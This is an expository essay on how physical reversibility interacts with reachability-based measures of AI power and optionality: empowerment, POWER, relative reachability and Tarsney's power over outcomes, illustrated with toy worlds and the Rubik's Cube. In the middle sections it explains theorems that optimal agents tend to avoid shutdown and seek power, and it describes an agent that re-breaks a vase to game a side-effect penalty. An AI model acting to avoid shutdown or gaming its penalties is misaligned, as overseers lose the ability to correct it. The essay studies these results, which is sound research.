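# Does physical reversibility undermine reachability-based measures of power and optionality?

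## The puzzle, and five things "reversible" can mean

Several formal measures in artificial intelligence and decision theory score an agent's position by the states the agent could still bring about from it. Researchers use them to define terms such as power, optionality and side effect. Under these measures, an agent with more states within reach has more options, and an action that puts states out of reach counts as a loss. Physical reversibility is a property of the known fundamental laws, under which two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. The two ideas are in tension because a measure of lost options requires something to be lost, and nothing is lost at the finest level of description.

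The owner of a letter can post it, copy it, produce it in court or keep it in a drawer. Once it has burned she can do none of these things, and any sensible measure of her options should fall. Physicists, however, use burning paper as a stock example of information that survives. Thorlacius, in *Black Holes and the Holographic Principle*, points out that measurements on the outgoing smoke and radiation could in principle yield everything a burned book contained. Hawking, in *Information Loss in Black Holes*, adds that someone who keeps the smoke and ashes of an encyclopedia has lost no information, but will find it difficult to read. According to the blog post *black hole information still lost* (2017), a sufficiently careful person could even reassemble the smoke and ash and "unburn" the book, though nobody will ever see it happen.

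This suggests an argument against the measures. If the letter can in principle be restored, the owner can still reach every state she could reach before the fire, so a measure that counts reachable states gives the same value before and after. A measure that gives the same value to every state under comparison is flat, and therefore useless. Whether the argument works depends on what "reversible" means and what counts as a state.

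### Microstates, macrostates and what the laws conserve

A microstate is a complete description of a system, down to every particle. For a classical gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. The space of all such descriptions is called phase space. A macrostate is a set of microstates that someone treats as the same for some purpose, such as all those with a given volume, temperature and pressure. The rule that groups them is called a coarse-graining. *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) gives the example of swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules in a gas, which changes its microstate but not its macrostate.

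Entropy, in the sense due to Ludwig Boltzmann, measures the size of a macrostate. If the macrostate M contains W microstates, its entropy is

$$S(M) = k \log W,$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant; in a continuous phase space the volume of the region takes the place of the count W. Suppose a partition confines a dilute gas to the left half of a box, and someone removes it. Each of the N molecules now has twice the room, so the region of phase space grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy by Nk log 2. With 10^22 molecules, that factor is a number with about 3 × 10^21 digits. The macrostate "ash, smoke and a slightly warmer room" is larger than the macrostate "letter on the table" in the same extravagant way.

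The laws of motion conserve a different volume, that of any set of microstates followed forward in time. By Liouville's theorem, the set may stretch and fold into thin filaments under Hamilton's equations, the standard form of classical mechanics, but its total volume stays constant. Trajectories also never cross, so each microstate has exactly one past and one future. This property is weaker than conservation of volume. A ball slowing down in syrup, with velocity v₀e^(−t), has a unique past at every moment, but a range of initial velocities shrinks steadily over time. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to the ball's equation because the equation leaves out the syrup's molecules. On a finite set of states, the difference between the two properties disappears, because a one-to-one map cannot change the number of states in a set.

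The quantum counterpart is unitary evolution. A closed system evolves by an operator U with U†U = 1, which preserves the overlap between any two states, so perfectly distinguishable states remain perfectly distinguishable. Applying U† to the final state gives back the initial one.

So how can the entropy grow while the volume stays fixed? The microstates compatible with the letter, carried forward through the fire, fill a set of the same volume as before, and this set occupies a minute fraction of the ash-and-smoke region. A letter with different words ends up in another minute set in the same region, and the two do not overlap. The difference between the letters survives as a difference between microstates within one macrostate, where nobody who can distinguish only macrostates will find it. (Why large systems tend towards the larger regions at all is a further problem, with a long literature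 of its own.)

### Two doubts about conservation

Textbook quantum mechanics has a second rule of change. A closed system evolves deterministically and unitarily, but a measured system collapses at random to a state that matches the outcome (Walleghem 2026, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*). Collapse does merge states. If one electron is prepared with its spin pointing left and another with its spin pointing right, and vertical measurements of both read "up", the two electrons then have the same spin state, which holds no trace of how each was prepared. Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event or only how a larger unitary evolution looks to an observer inside it. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, assumes that closed systems always evolve unitarily, and acknowledges that his assumptions more or less amount to the many-worlds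 interpretation, in which no collapse occurs.

The other doubt about reversibility comes from black holes. Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole radiates, and in the approximation he used, the radiation carried no information about what had fallen in. Many different initial states would then end in the same thermal radiation. He later argued that evaporation preserves information. Raju (2024), in *How does information emerge from a black hole?*, describes unitary evaporation, which preserves information, as now generally accepted. Walleghem writes that much recent work hints that information survives, but that a full resolution "remains elusive". The physicist Thomas Hartman says of the same progress, "I don't call it solved," in Scientific American's *Does the universe keep secrets?*

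Neither doubt resolves the puzzle. The fire involves no black hole, and the same puzzle arises in a classical model of the fire, which has no wavefunction collapse.

### Five senses of the word

The word "reversible" has several meanings, which has long caused trouble in physics. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls the word a considerable source of confusion, and Uffink (2001), in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, attributes much of the dispute over the second law to it. Five of its meanings matter for measures of options, and they apply to different kinds of things.

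| Sense | What has the property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Returnable | A move, for a given agent | Walking from the kitchen to the hall through a door that stays open |
| Bijection | A single action, as a map on states | A quarter turn of one face of a Rubik's cube |
| Information-conserving dynamics | A whole closed system, agent included | A sealed room with the owner, the letter and the fire inside |
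| Time-reversal symmetry | The laws | A planet's orbit, which obeys the same mechanics when the film runs backwards |
| Thermodynamic reversibility | A process | Compressing a gas ever more slowly, in the ideal limit |

A move is returnable when the agent afterwards has some course of action that leads back to the earlier state, even if the route back differs from the route out. Uffink discusses a closely related idea, recoverability, and his treatment shows two questions that the definition leaves open. The first is how much must be restored. Max Planck required complete recovery, in which the surroundings are restored along with the system, and hardly any everyday action meets that standard. The second is whether "possible" means what a theory allows, what the actual world makes available, or what is available to us. A measure of an agent's options needs the last meaning, with the agent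 in place of "us".

*Learning to Undo* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), measures returnability by estimating the probability that an agent will get back to a state within K steps of taking an action there. Each time the agent takes an action in a state, the algorithm records a 1 if the agent returns in time and a 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is a running average of these scores, so it depends on what the agent does as well as what it could do. If the agent never tries to go back, even walking through an open door will get a low score.

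An action is a bijection when it pairs every state with exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor. The related notion in computing is logical reversibility, which *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) defines as the property of never sending two inputs to the same output. A bijective action need not be returnable. Put an agent on an infinite line of squares, one for each integer, and give it a single action, a step to the right:

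$$x \mapsto x + 1.$$

The action is a bijection and loses no information, so anyone who sees the agent arrive on square 7 can infer that it came from square 6, but the agent will never return to square 6. An action can also be returnable, meaning that the agent can get back to the earlier state, without being a bijection. If a lamp has separate "on" and "off" buttons, pressing "off" leaves it dark whether it was lit or dark before. This merges two states, yet the agent can restore either one whenever it likes.

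A single action can be irreversible even when the closed system around it evolves one-to-one. When someone presses "off" on the same lamp, the lamp's previous condition leaves a difference in the wiring and the warmth of the room, and everything in the room together still evolves one-to-one. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) cites Charles Bennett's general result that any irreversible logical operation can form part of a larger reversible one. Even when every action is bijective, a rule for choosing among the actions can make the evolution many-to-one. An agent on the line that steps right from square 0 and left from square 2 lands on square 1 both times, so two starting states lead to the same state in a description that covers only the squares.

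A closed system can also return to its starting state without anyone in it having the power to take it there. The post *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* compares Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which different patterns can evolve into the same one, with grids that follow reversible rules. It notes that our universe appears to be reversible. On a finite board, a system following a reversible rule always returns to its starting state. If the sealed room were a finite, reversible board, the letter would eventually reappear, but its owner would also return to her earlier state of mind and burn it again. One commenter concludes that long-term optimization is impossible in such a world because the system visits all accessible states equally often. Another objects that an optimizer able to choose the initial state influences which states are accessible.

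Time-reversal symmetry is a property of laws. By Uffink's test, a theory is time-symmetric if, for every process it allows, it also allows the process you would see by playing a film of it backwards (in mechanics, the same positions with opposite momenta). The ball in syrup fails this test because its equation has no solution in which the ball speeds up unaided, even though each of its velocities has a unique past. A fair random walk passes, even though no position in it has a unique predecessor. A symmetric law can also have solutions that never return to where they began. *The arrow of time* explains that each irreversible solution of such a law has a time-reversed counterpart that is just as irreversible.

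The symmetry also doesn't give anyone the ability to reverse the process. Josef Loschmidt observed in the 1870s that mechanics allows every molecular motion to run backwards. Kelvin considered how one might bring that about, and imagined the molecules colliding with "molecular cricket bats". Classical mechanics has a solution in which ash, smoke and light converge into a letter, but the letter's owner cannot bring it about without a way to reverse all those motions.

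Finally, thermodynamic reversibility means that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not rise. Wallace treats reversible processes as an idealized limit of real ones that generate less and less entropy. A light switch is easily returnable, and toggling it is a bijection on the states "on" and "off", but using it dissipates heat. A ten-watt lamp left on for one second adds ten joules of heat to the room. At 300 kelvin, this raises the entropy by about 0.03 joules per kelvin, or about 3.5 × 10^21 bits, and switching the lamp off does not undo the increase.

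Neither logical nor thermodynamic reversibility implies the other. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* gives the example of the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one bit if a second bit is 1. The gate is logically reversible because it is a bijection on the pair of bits, but a device can run it in a thermodynamically reversible or irreversible way. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible because it merges two logical states, but *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* shows that a sufficiently slow erasure produces no net entropy, because the heat it emits, kT ln 2 at temperature T, raises the entropy of the surroundings by exactly as much as the entropy of the memory falls. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* attributes dissipation in real devices to imperfect physical implementation, whether or not the operation is logically reversible.

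Several of these properties also depend on the level of description. The switch is returnable if a state is "lamp on" or "lamp off", but not if a state is the position of every molecule in the room. The "off" button merges two states of the lamp but no microstates. Wallace argues that even the rule that entropy never decreases holds only relative to a coarse-graining. So the owner of the burned letter has lost it for good at the level at which she reads and posts letters, even though the microstate of the room still determines every word. At which level of description, and for which sense of reversibility, does a measure of options still give different values to the owner with a letter and the owner with a heap of ash?

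## Measures of power built on what can be reached

Comparing the letter owner's options before and after the fire requires a model of what she can do and what would follow. Most formal measures of options use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount rate. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

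A process is deterministic if every action has a single certain outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one can draw such a model as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. A small graph for the letter has three states: letter on the desk, letter in the drawer, and ash. While the letter exists, its owner can leave it where it is, move it to the other place or burn it. Once it is ash, every action leaves it as ash, so ash is an absorbing state. Whoever drew the graph chose to include only three states and to draw no arrow from ash to another state. The mathematics doesn't require either choice, and the argument from physical reversibility is an objection to those choices.

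### Counting states

The simplest measure is the number of states the agent can bring about in n steps. For n = 1, the owner can reach three states from the desk, three from the drawer and one from the ash, and these counts stay the same for larger n.

The number of reachable states can also vary when every move can be undone. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent in a ten-by-ten maze. By their figures, the agent can reach 46 cells in five moves from the best starting cell but only 11 from the worst. It can always walk back the way it came, so the difference comes from the walls and the short horizon. With unlimited time, the agent can reach all hundred cells from any starting cell.

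This holds for any deterministic process. If an agent can move from one state to another and back, it can eventually reach the same states from both, because it can always go to the other one first. So without a limit on the number of steps, the count can fall only when the agent makes a move from which it cannot return.

Counting reachable outcomes works poorly when outcomes are random. A gambler who spins a roulette wheel can get any of 37 results but cannot control which.

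### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of control that handles randomness. They treat the agent's actions as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. Let A stand for a sequence of n actions and S for the sensor reading after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

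Here H(S) is the Shannon entropy of the reading, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Their difference, I(A;S), is the mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its choice of actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. The gambler's empowerment is zero because knowing when he spun the wheel doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the number.

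In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. Each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(S). The entropy of a variable with m possible values is at most log₂ m, and it equals log₂ m when all the values are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one action sequence for each reachable reading and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. Therefore

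$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \log_2 (\text{number of sensor readings reachable in } n \text{ steps}).$$

The owner has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while the letter exists, and zero bits afterwards.

When different action sequences lead to the same outcome, empowerment is lower than the number of sequences would suggest. On an open square grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still has 25 sequences of two actions, but they end in only 13 cells because, for example, moving left then right ends in the same cell as standing still twice. After five steps, 3,125 sequences end in 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effect and empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling the death of an agent eaten by a predator this way. In an absorbing state, all actions have the same effect by definition.

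Merging depends on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid, which the agent could push by walking into it. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as without the box. When the sensor also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two walks that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. The physics of the grid was the same in both cases, so empowerment varied between cells only because of the change in sensing.

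*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a variant that measures the influence of actions on the entire sequence of states and lets the agent react to what it sees along the way. In a deterministic world, this variant equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. Two walks on the grid that reach the same cell by different routes now count separately, so two steps give log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits instead of log₂ 13 = 3.70. Measures based on the entropy of paths are similar.

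Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that control over many outcomes is useful under some conditions. They prove that, in a finite process, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward function it learns about later, provided that the distribution of possible rewards favours no direction over another. The guarantee fails if the distribution is lopsided or the state space is continuous. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment can reject an interface through which she could attain every goal she might have, in favour of one that gives her control over any number of details irrelevant to all those goals.

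Measuring empowerment over a fixed number of steps also creates a technical problem, because the result can depend on whether that number is odd or even. Suppose an agent at a hub must step to one of two neighbouring rooms, and from either room must step back. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, and after an even number it can only be at the hub. Its empowerment at the hub therefore keeps alternating between one bit and zero as the horizon lengthens, although its situation is the same. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and replace the fixed horizon with a discount rate.

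### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, and the agent's ability to achieve it from state s by the optimal value V*_R(s, γ), the discounted total reward that the best policy for R would collect. They then average over a distribution D of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

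The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is a graph with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut itself down, go left or go right, and it can't return from any of these moves. Shutdown is a terminal state, their term for a state where every action leads back to that same state. Going right takes the agent through an entrance to a pair of states, and in either one it can stay or switch to the other. Going left leads to a similar pair, except that the agent can stay in only one of the two and must leave the other immediately.

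Let the reward of each state be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. POWER is then easy to work out by hand:

- At shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever. The average of one uniform draw is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
- In either state on the right, the agent can spend all its future time in the better of two states. The expected maximum of two draws is 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 for every γ.
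- In the resting state on the left, the agent can enjoy a better neighbour only every other step. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from nearly 2/3 for a very impatient agent to 7/12 for a very patient one.

Of these three positions, the one on the right is the best placed. The start is better still for a patient agent, which can choose among four states to stay in. As γ approaches 1, the start's POWER is at least 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws, and each of the three possible moves lowers the agent's POWER. In the letter example, the owner has POWER of 3/4 while the letter exists, because she can move in one step to the best of three states and stay there. Her POWER falls to 1/2 after the fire.

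POWER is therefore sensitive to absorbing states and irreversible moves. It also depends on delays, as the left-hand pair shows, but delays matter less to a patient agent. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step, the difference in their POWER approaches zero as γ approaches 1. This result becomes important when the agent can return from every move.

The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function, however obscure that policy is. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, the agent can end in any of five terminal states, but reaching either of two of them requires finding a single action among 10^(10^10) others.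 With uniform rewards and a patient agent, POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found the three easy terminal states, and 5/6 for one that knows all five. A policy that reassembles a burned letter from smoke and ash, if the model contains one, would be about as hard to find as those two actions.

### Shutdown and one-way forks

With a different distribution of rewards, the ranking can change. If D makes it certain that only shutdown carries a reward, then shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove statements about "most" reward functions, which they define by considering every way of shuffling a function's rewards among the states. A statement such as "the right has more POWER than shutdown" holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the right as favour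 shutdown.

One condition is enough to guarantee this. Each policy has a record of the discounted time it spends in each state, and each position has a set containing the records of all policies available from it. If the set for position s contains a copy of the set for s′, after swapping the labels of some states, then s has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. The right-hand pair contains a copy of the left-hand pair, which contains a copy of shutdown.

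Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so the results on shutdown use a coarser concept, the recurrent state distribution. This is the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run, regardless of the steps it took to get there. For an agent that maximises its average reward per step, only these shares matter. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, such an agent will not come to rest in a given state if it could rest in others instead.

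Putting a reward of 1 on one state of the eight-state graph and 0 on the rest gives eight possible reward functions. Shutting down is optimal for one of them, which rewards the shutdown state, and a mistake for the four that reward a state in the left or right pair. The other three reward the start or one of the two entrances, where the agent can never stay, so every policy has the same long-run average reward of zero.

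But a result about where agents end up does not show which states they avoid on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Idling there forever is suboptimal for most reward functions, but the robot may still cross that spot many times. Shutdown is different because it is terminal, so an agent that ends up anywhere else can never have entered it. From this, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for instance, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of recurrent state distributions available.

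The same reasoning applies to forks in general. Suppose two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap, and the first action's set contains a copy of the second's. Then the first action tends to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward, and it tends to give more POWER. Turner and colleagues say such forks seem reasonably common "in environments with irreversible actions". The lack of overlap matters because, if a machine could switch itself back on or count on someone else to do it, the theorem would still imply that the machine tends not to stay off forever, but not that it tends to avoid being switched off.

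Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that these results tell us much about real agents, because an agent maximises the rewards it has, not shuffled versions of them. He also notes that the theorems would favour entering shutdown if shutdown were a large enough network of connected states with no exit, rather than a single state. Both objections concern what the theorems predict about behaviour, not the mathematics or the role of one-way moves in the proofs.

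### Relative reachability

The count, empowerment and POWER each give a state a single number, so they can miss a loss that a gain elsewhere makes up for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, imagine an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. Its empowerment could stay the same, though the sushi has gone. Their own measure asks about each state separately. The reachability of state y from state x is

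$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount rate used only for this purpose. If y is k certain steps away, its reachability is γ_r^k. If there is no route, it is zero. With γ_r = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

The agent pays a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

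$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

The designer multiplies this penalty by a constant and subtracts the result from the agent's task reward. In the letter example, with the letter on the desk as the baseline, the penalty is (1 − γ_r)/3 for moving it to the drawer and (1 + γ_r)/3 for burning it. As γ_r approaches 1, the first penalty approaches 0 and the second approaches 2/3. Without discounting, only irreversible moves carry a penalty.

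Krakovna and colleagues motivate relative reachability with an agent that has to cross a room and would break a vase if it took the shortest path. If the agent can stand in any of k places and the vase is either whole or broken, there are 2k states. The agent can eventually reach all of them while the vase is whole, but only the k broken-vase states afterwards, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases better, but perhaps not by as much as one would like. If the agent can break each vase separately, the penalty for breaking m of them is 1 − 2^(−m), so the second vase adds a quarter and the hundredth adds practically nothing. Over a long enough horizon, empowerment falls by exactly one bit per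 vase.

Their experiments on small grids show how much depends on one-way moves. In one, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing, so the vase breaks. With γ_r = 0.99, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because this brought the world closer to the baseline. With γ_r = 1, it did not put the vase back, because taking a vase off the belt is returnable and so there was no penalty to undo.

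In another experiment, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner where it would be stuck for good. The agent could push the box back after moving it to the side, but it would then be standing in a different place, so it could not restore the exact starting state after either move. The cruder measure requires exact restoration, so even on this small grid it gave both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the corner received a larger penalty because it puts many more states out of reach, so the agent took the longer, safer route.

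### Power over outcomes

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power without a Markov decision process. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and ends at one of a fixed, finite set of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. One position confers more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. In the simplest version, the lotteries available from the weaker position are a proper subset of those available from the stronger one. A stricter version requires the stronger position's range of lotteries to extend beyond the weaker one's in every direction. Two looser versions allow outcomes to be relabelled before the comparison, much as Turner and colleagues do with states.

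These relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. An agent that is content with almost everything prefers the power to rule out any one outcome, while an agent that is content with almost nothing prefers the power to make any one outcome somewhat more likely. So no complete ranking can predict which position an agent with unknown goals will choose.

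A tree has no loops, so no choice leads back to an earlier point, and every outcome is final. Tarsney's treatment of death also relies on merging. A dead agent has one strategy and one lottery, and Tarsney supposes that a living agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, so the living agent has at least as much power as the dead one.

The definition depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose they are "posted", "kept" and "burned". The owner of the letter can bring about all three and the owner of the ash only "burned", so the owner of the letter has more power. But if "burned" is divided by the day of the fire, the owner of the ash may be certain of "burned on Monday", which someone who still has the letter on Tuesday can no longer bring about. Neither set of lotteries then contains the other, so neither position ranks above the other. The stricter relation fails even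 more easily. If the outcomes also record how a distant coin lands, and the agent cannot influence the coin, then no position lets the agent change the coin's probabilities, and the relation never holds. Tarsney assumes a fixed list of outcomes and does not say how to draw it up, though he remarks that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible "if outcomes are individuated finely enough".

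## When every action is a bijection

Burning costs the owner of the letter her options because it sends two different states, letter on the desk and letter in the drawer, to the same heap of ash. In a description that keeps every microstate apart, no action can do this. Suppose that a system has N states, with N finite, and that every action is a bijection, which on a finite set is also called a permutation. Suppose also that the agent stands outside the system, like someone playing with a puzzle, so that its memory and its next choice are not part of the state. (An agent inside the closed system is a different case.)

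### Undoing by repetition

Under these assumptions the agent can return from every move, even if no single action reverses another. Take an action π and a state x, and keep repeating the action:

$$x,\ \pi(x),\ \pi^2(x),\ \pi^3(x),\ \dots$$

There are only N states, so some state must eventually appear a second time. The first to do so is x itself. If it were a later state, that state would have two different predecessors, one from each arrival, and a permutation allows only one. So the sequence returns to x after k steps, where k is at most N. An agent that has just moved from x to π(x) can therefore get back by taking the same action k − 1 more times. It can retrace a longer route by undoing each move in this way, starting with the last, so if y is reachable from x, then x is reachable from y.

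*A Rubik's Cube inspired approach to Clifford synthesis* (2023) numbers the cube's 48 movable stickers and treats each turn as a permutation of them. Solving the cube then means finding turns that combine into the inverse of its current state. If the cube started out solved, repeating the sequence that scrambled it will always solve it eventually. For example, after a clockwise quarter turn of the right face and then one of the top face, repeating those two turns 104 more times solves the cube. Two anticlockwise turns would be quicker, but a player who can only turn faces clockwise can still undo any scramble.

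Reachability therefore divides the states into classes. The agent can reach every state in its own class and no state outside it.

The result also holds with some kinds of randomness. If an action applies a randomly drawn permutation each time, the probabilities of reaching any given state from each of the states sum to 1. A crowd of agents spread evenly over the states therefore stays evenly spread. This means agents can't drift into a region and never leave, because the crowd there would grow. An agent that keeps repeating the action will therefore return to its earlier state with probability 1.

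### What becomes flat

The agent can therefore never enter an absorbing state, because such a state is its own predecessor under every action and cannot have another. The same is true of larger traps. If a permutation maps a finite set of states into itself, the images of those states fill the set, so no state outside can map into it. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* uses this kind of argument for "spaceships", patterns that travel across a grid of cells. When two spaceships collide under a reversible rule, some live cells must eventually leave any bounded region around the collision. Otherwise the spaceships would have entered a trap from outside.

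The three-state graph of the letter is impossible under these assumptions. Giving the ash two states, one for a letter burned on the desk and one for a letter burned in the drawer, would repair it. But "burn" would then have to send the two ash states to the desk and the drawer, the only places left, so holding a match to the ash would restore the letter. With a million ash states in a row for each location, the letter would still come back after the owner burned the ash about a million times.

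With no limit on the number of steps, every state in a class can reach the same number of states, which is the size of the class. Doing nothing is also one of the actions, so the baseline state is in the same class as the state the agent has brought about, and the same states are reachable from both. Undiscounted relative reachability, which penalises only irreversible moves, therefore gives a penalty of zero, even if the agent breaks a hundred vases.

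Attainable utility, a related penalty that Krakovna and colleagues compare with relative reachability, can still vary between states. It averages the absolute change in optimal value over a list of reward functions. Suppose an agent can stay or switch between two rooms at every step, with a reward of 1 per step in the first room and 0 in the second. The optimal value is 1/(1 − γ) in the first room and γ/(1 − γ) in the second, so the difference is exactly 1 for every γ. This is the loss from collecting the first reward one step late, and it becomes negligible only as a share of the total value as γ approaches 1.

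POWER is an average per step, so it does become flat. The result of Turner and colleagues on two states s and s′ that lead to each other with certainty in one step comes from an explicit bound. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

$$\big|\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_D(s',\gamma)\big| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

This is because an agent in the worse position can use its first step to move to the better one. That step has weight 1 − γ in the average, and the agent loses at most c − b on it.

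When the agent undoes moves by repetition, the way back may be much longer than one step. The proposition doesn't cover longer routes, but one can derive a version that does from the lemma behind it. For a move that leads with certainty from x to x′, the lemma gives

$$\text{POWER}_D(x,\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\text{POWER}_D(x',\gamma).$$

Applying this to each step of a route of length d from s to s′ gives

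$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma^d)\,b + \gamma^d\,\text{POWER}_D(s',\gamma).$$

POWER never exceeds c, so the POWER of s is at most (c − b)(1 − γ^d) below that of s′. If s can also be reached from s′ within d steps, the same bound holds in the other direction. For any fixed d, the bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so all the states in a class have the same POWER in the limit.

How patient the agent must be depends on d. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, two states one step apart differ in POWER by at most 0.01, and two states 20 steps apart by at most 0.18. At 500 steps the bound is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. The bound stays below 0.1 only if the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at least about ten times the length of the route.

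### A world with four states

At short horizons, a measure can still distinguish between states when every action is a permutation. Let action a send 1→2→3→4→1, and let action b send 1→2→4→3→1. The table shows how many states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

| Start | a leads to | b leads to | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
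| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

State 1 is the worst starting state because both actions lead from it to state 2. Its one-step empowerment is therefore zero, the same as for the dead agent in Klyubin and colleagues' model. Each action is a permutation, so it never merges two states, but two different permutations can still send the same state to the same place. The disadvantage lasts for three steps. From the fourth step on, the agent can be in any of the four states wherever it started, so empowerment is two bits everywhere.

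POWER behaves similarly. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a very impatient agent has POWER of 1/2 in state 1 and 2/3 in the others. For a very patient agent, POWER approaches about 0.61 in all four states. This is the expected average reward on the best loop, which runs either back and forth between 3 and 4, or through 1, 2 and the better of 3 and 4. No state is more than two steps from any other, so at γ = 0.99 POWER differs by less than 0.02 between states.

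An agent can also sometimes return faster by combining actions than by repeating one. If it has moved from 1 to 2, it can return by taking action a three more times, or in two steps by taking a and then b.

### Rubik's Cube

On a Rubik's Cube, the count is the same from every position at any given horizon. *God's Number is 20* lists how many positions lie at each distance from the solved cube, counting any twist of one face as a single turn. There are 18 positions at one turn, 243 at two, 3,240 at three and 43,239 at four. Of the roughly 4.3 × 10^19 positions, about two-thirds are 18 turns away, and none is more than 20 away. If only quarter turns are allowed, the maximum is 26, according to *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*.

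These figures would be the same from any other starting position. If the stickers on a scrambled cube were rearranged so that it looked solved, the mechanism would be unchanged, so the same turns would lead to the same number of different positions. POWER is also the same at every position, for every γ, if the positions' rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. The four-state world lacks this symmetry because state 1 is the only state with a single exit.

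People who scramble a cube still feel they have made things worse, because they want one particular position. The hardest positions are 20 turns from the solved cube, but just as many positions can be reached from them within any given number of turns as from the solved cube. Discounted relative reachability detects the change because it compares the two situations position by position. A turn brings some positions closer and takes others further away. These gains and losses sum to zero, but the penalty counts only the losses.

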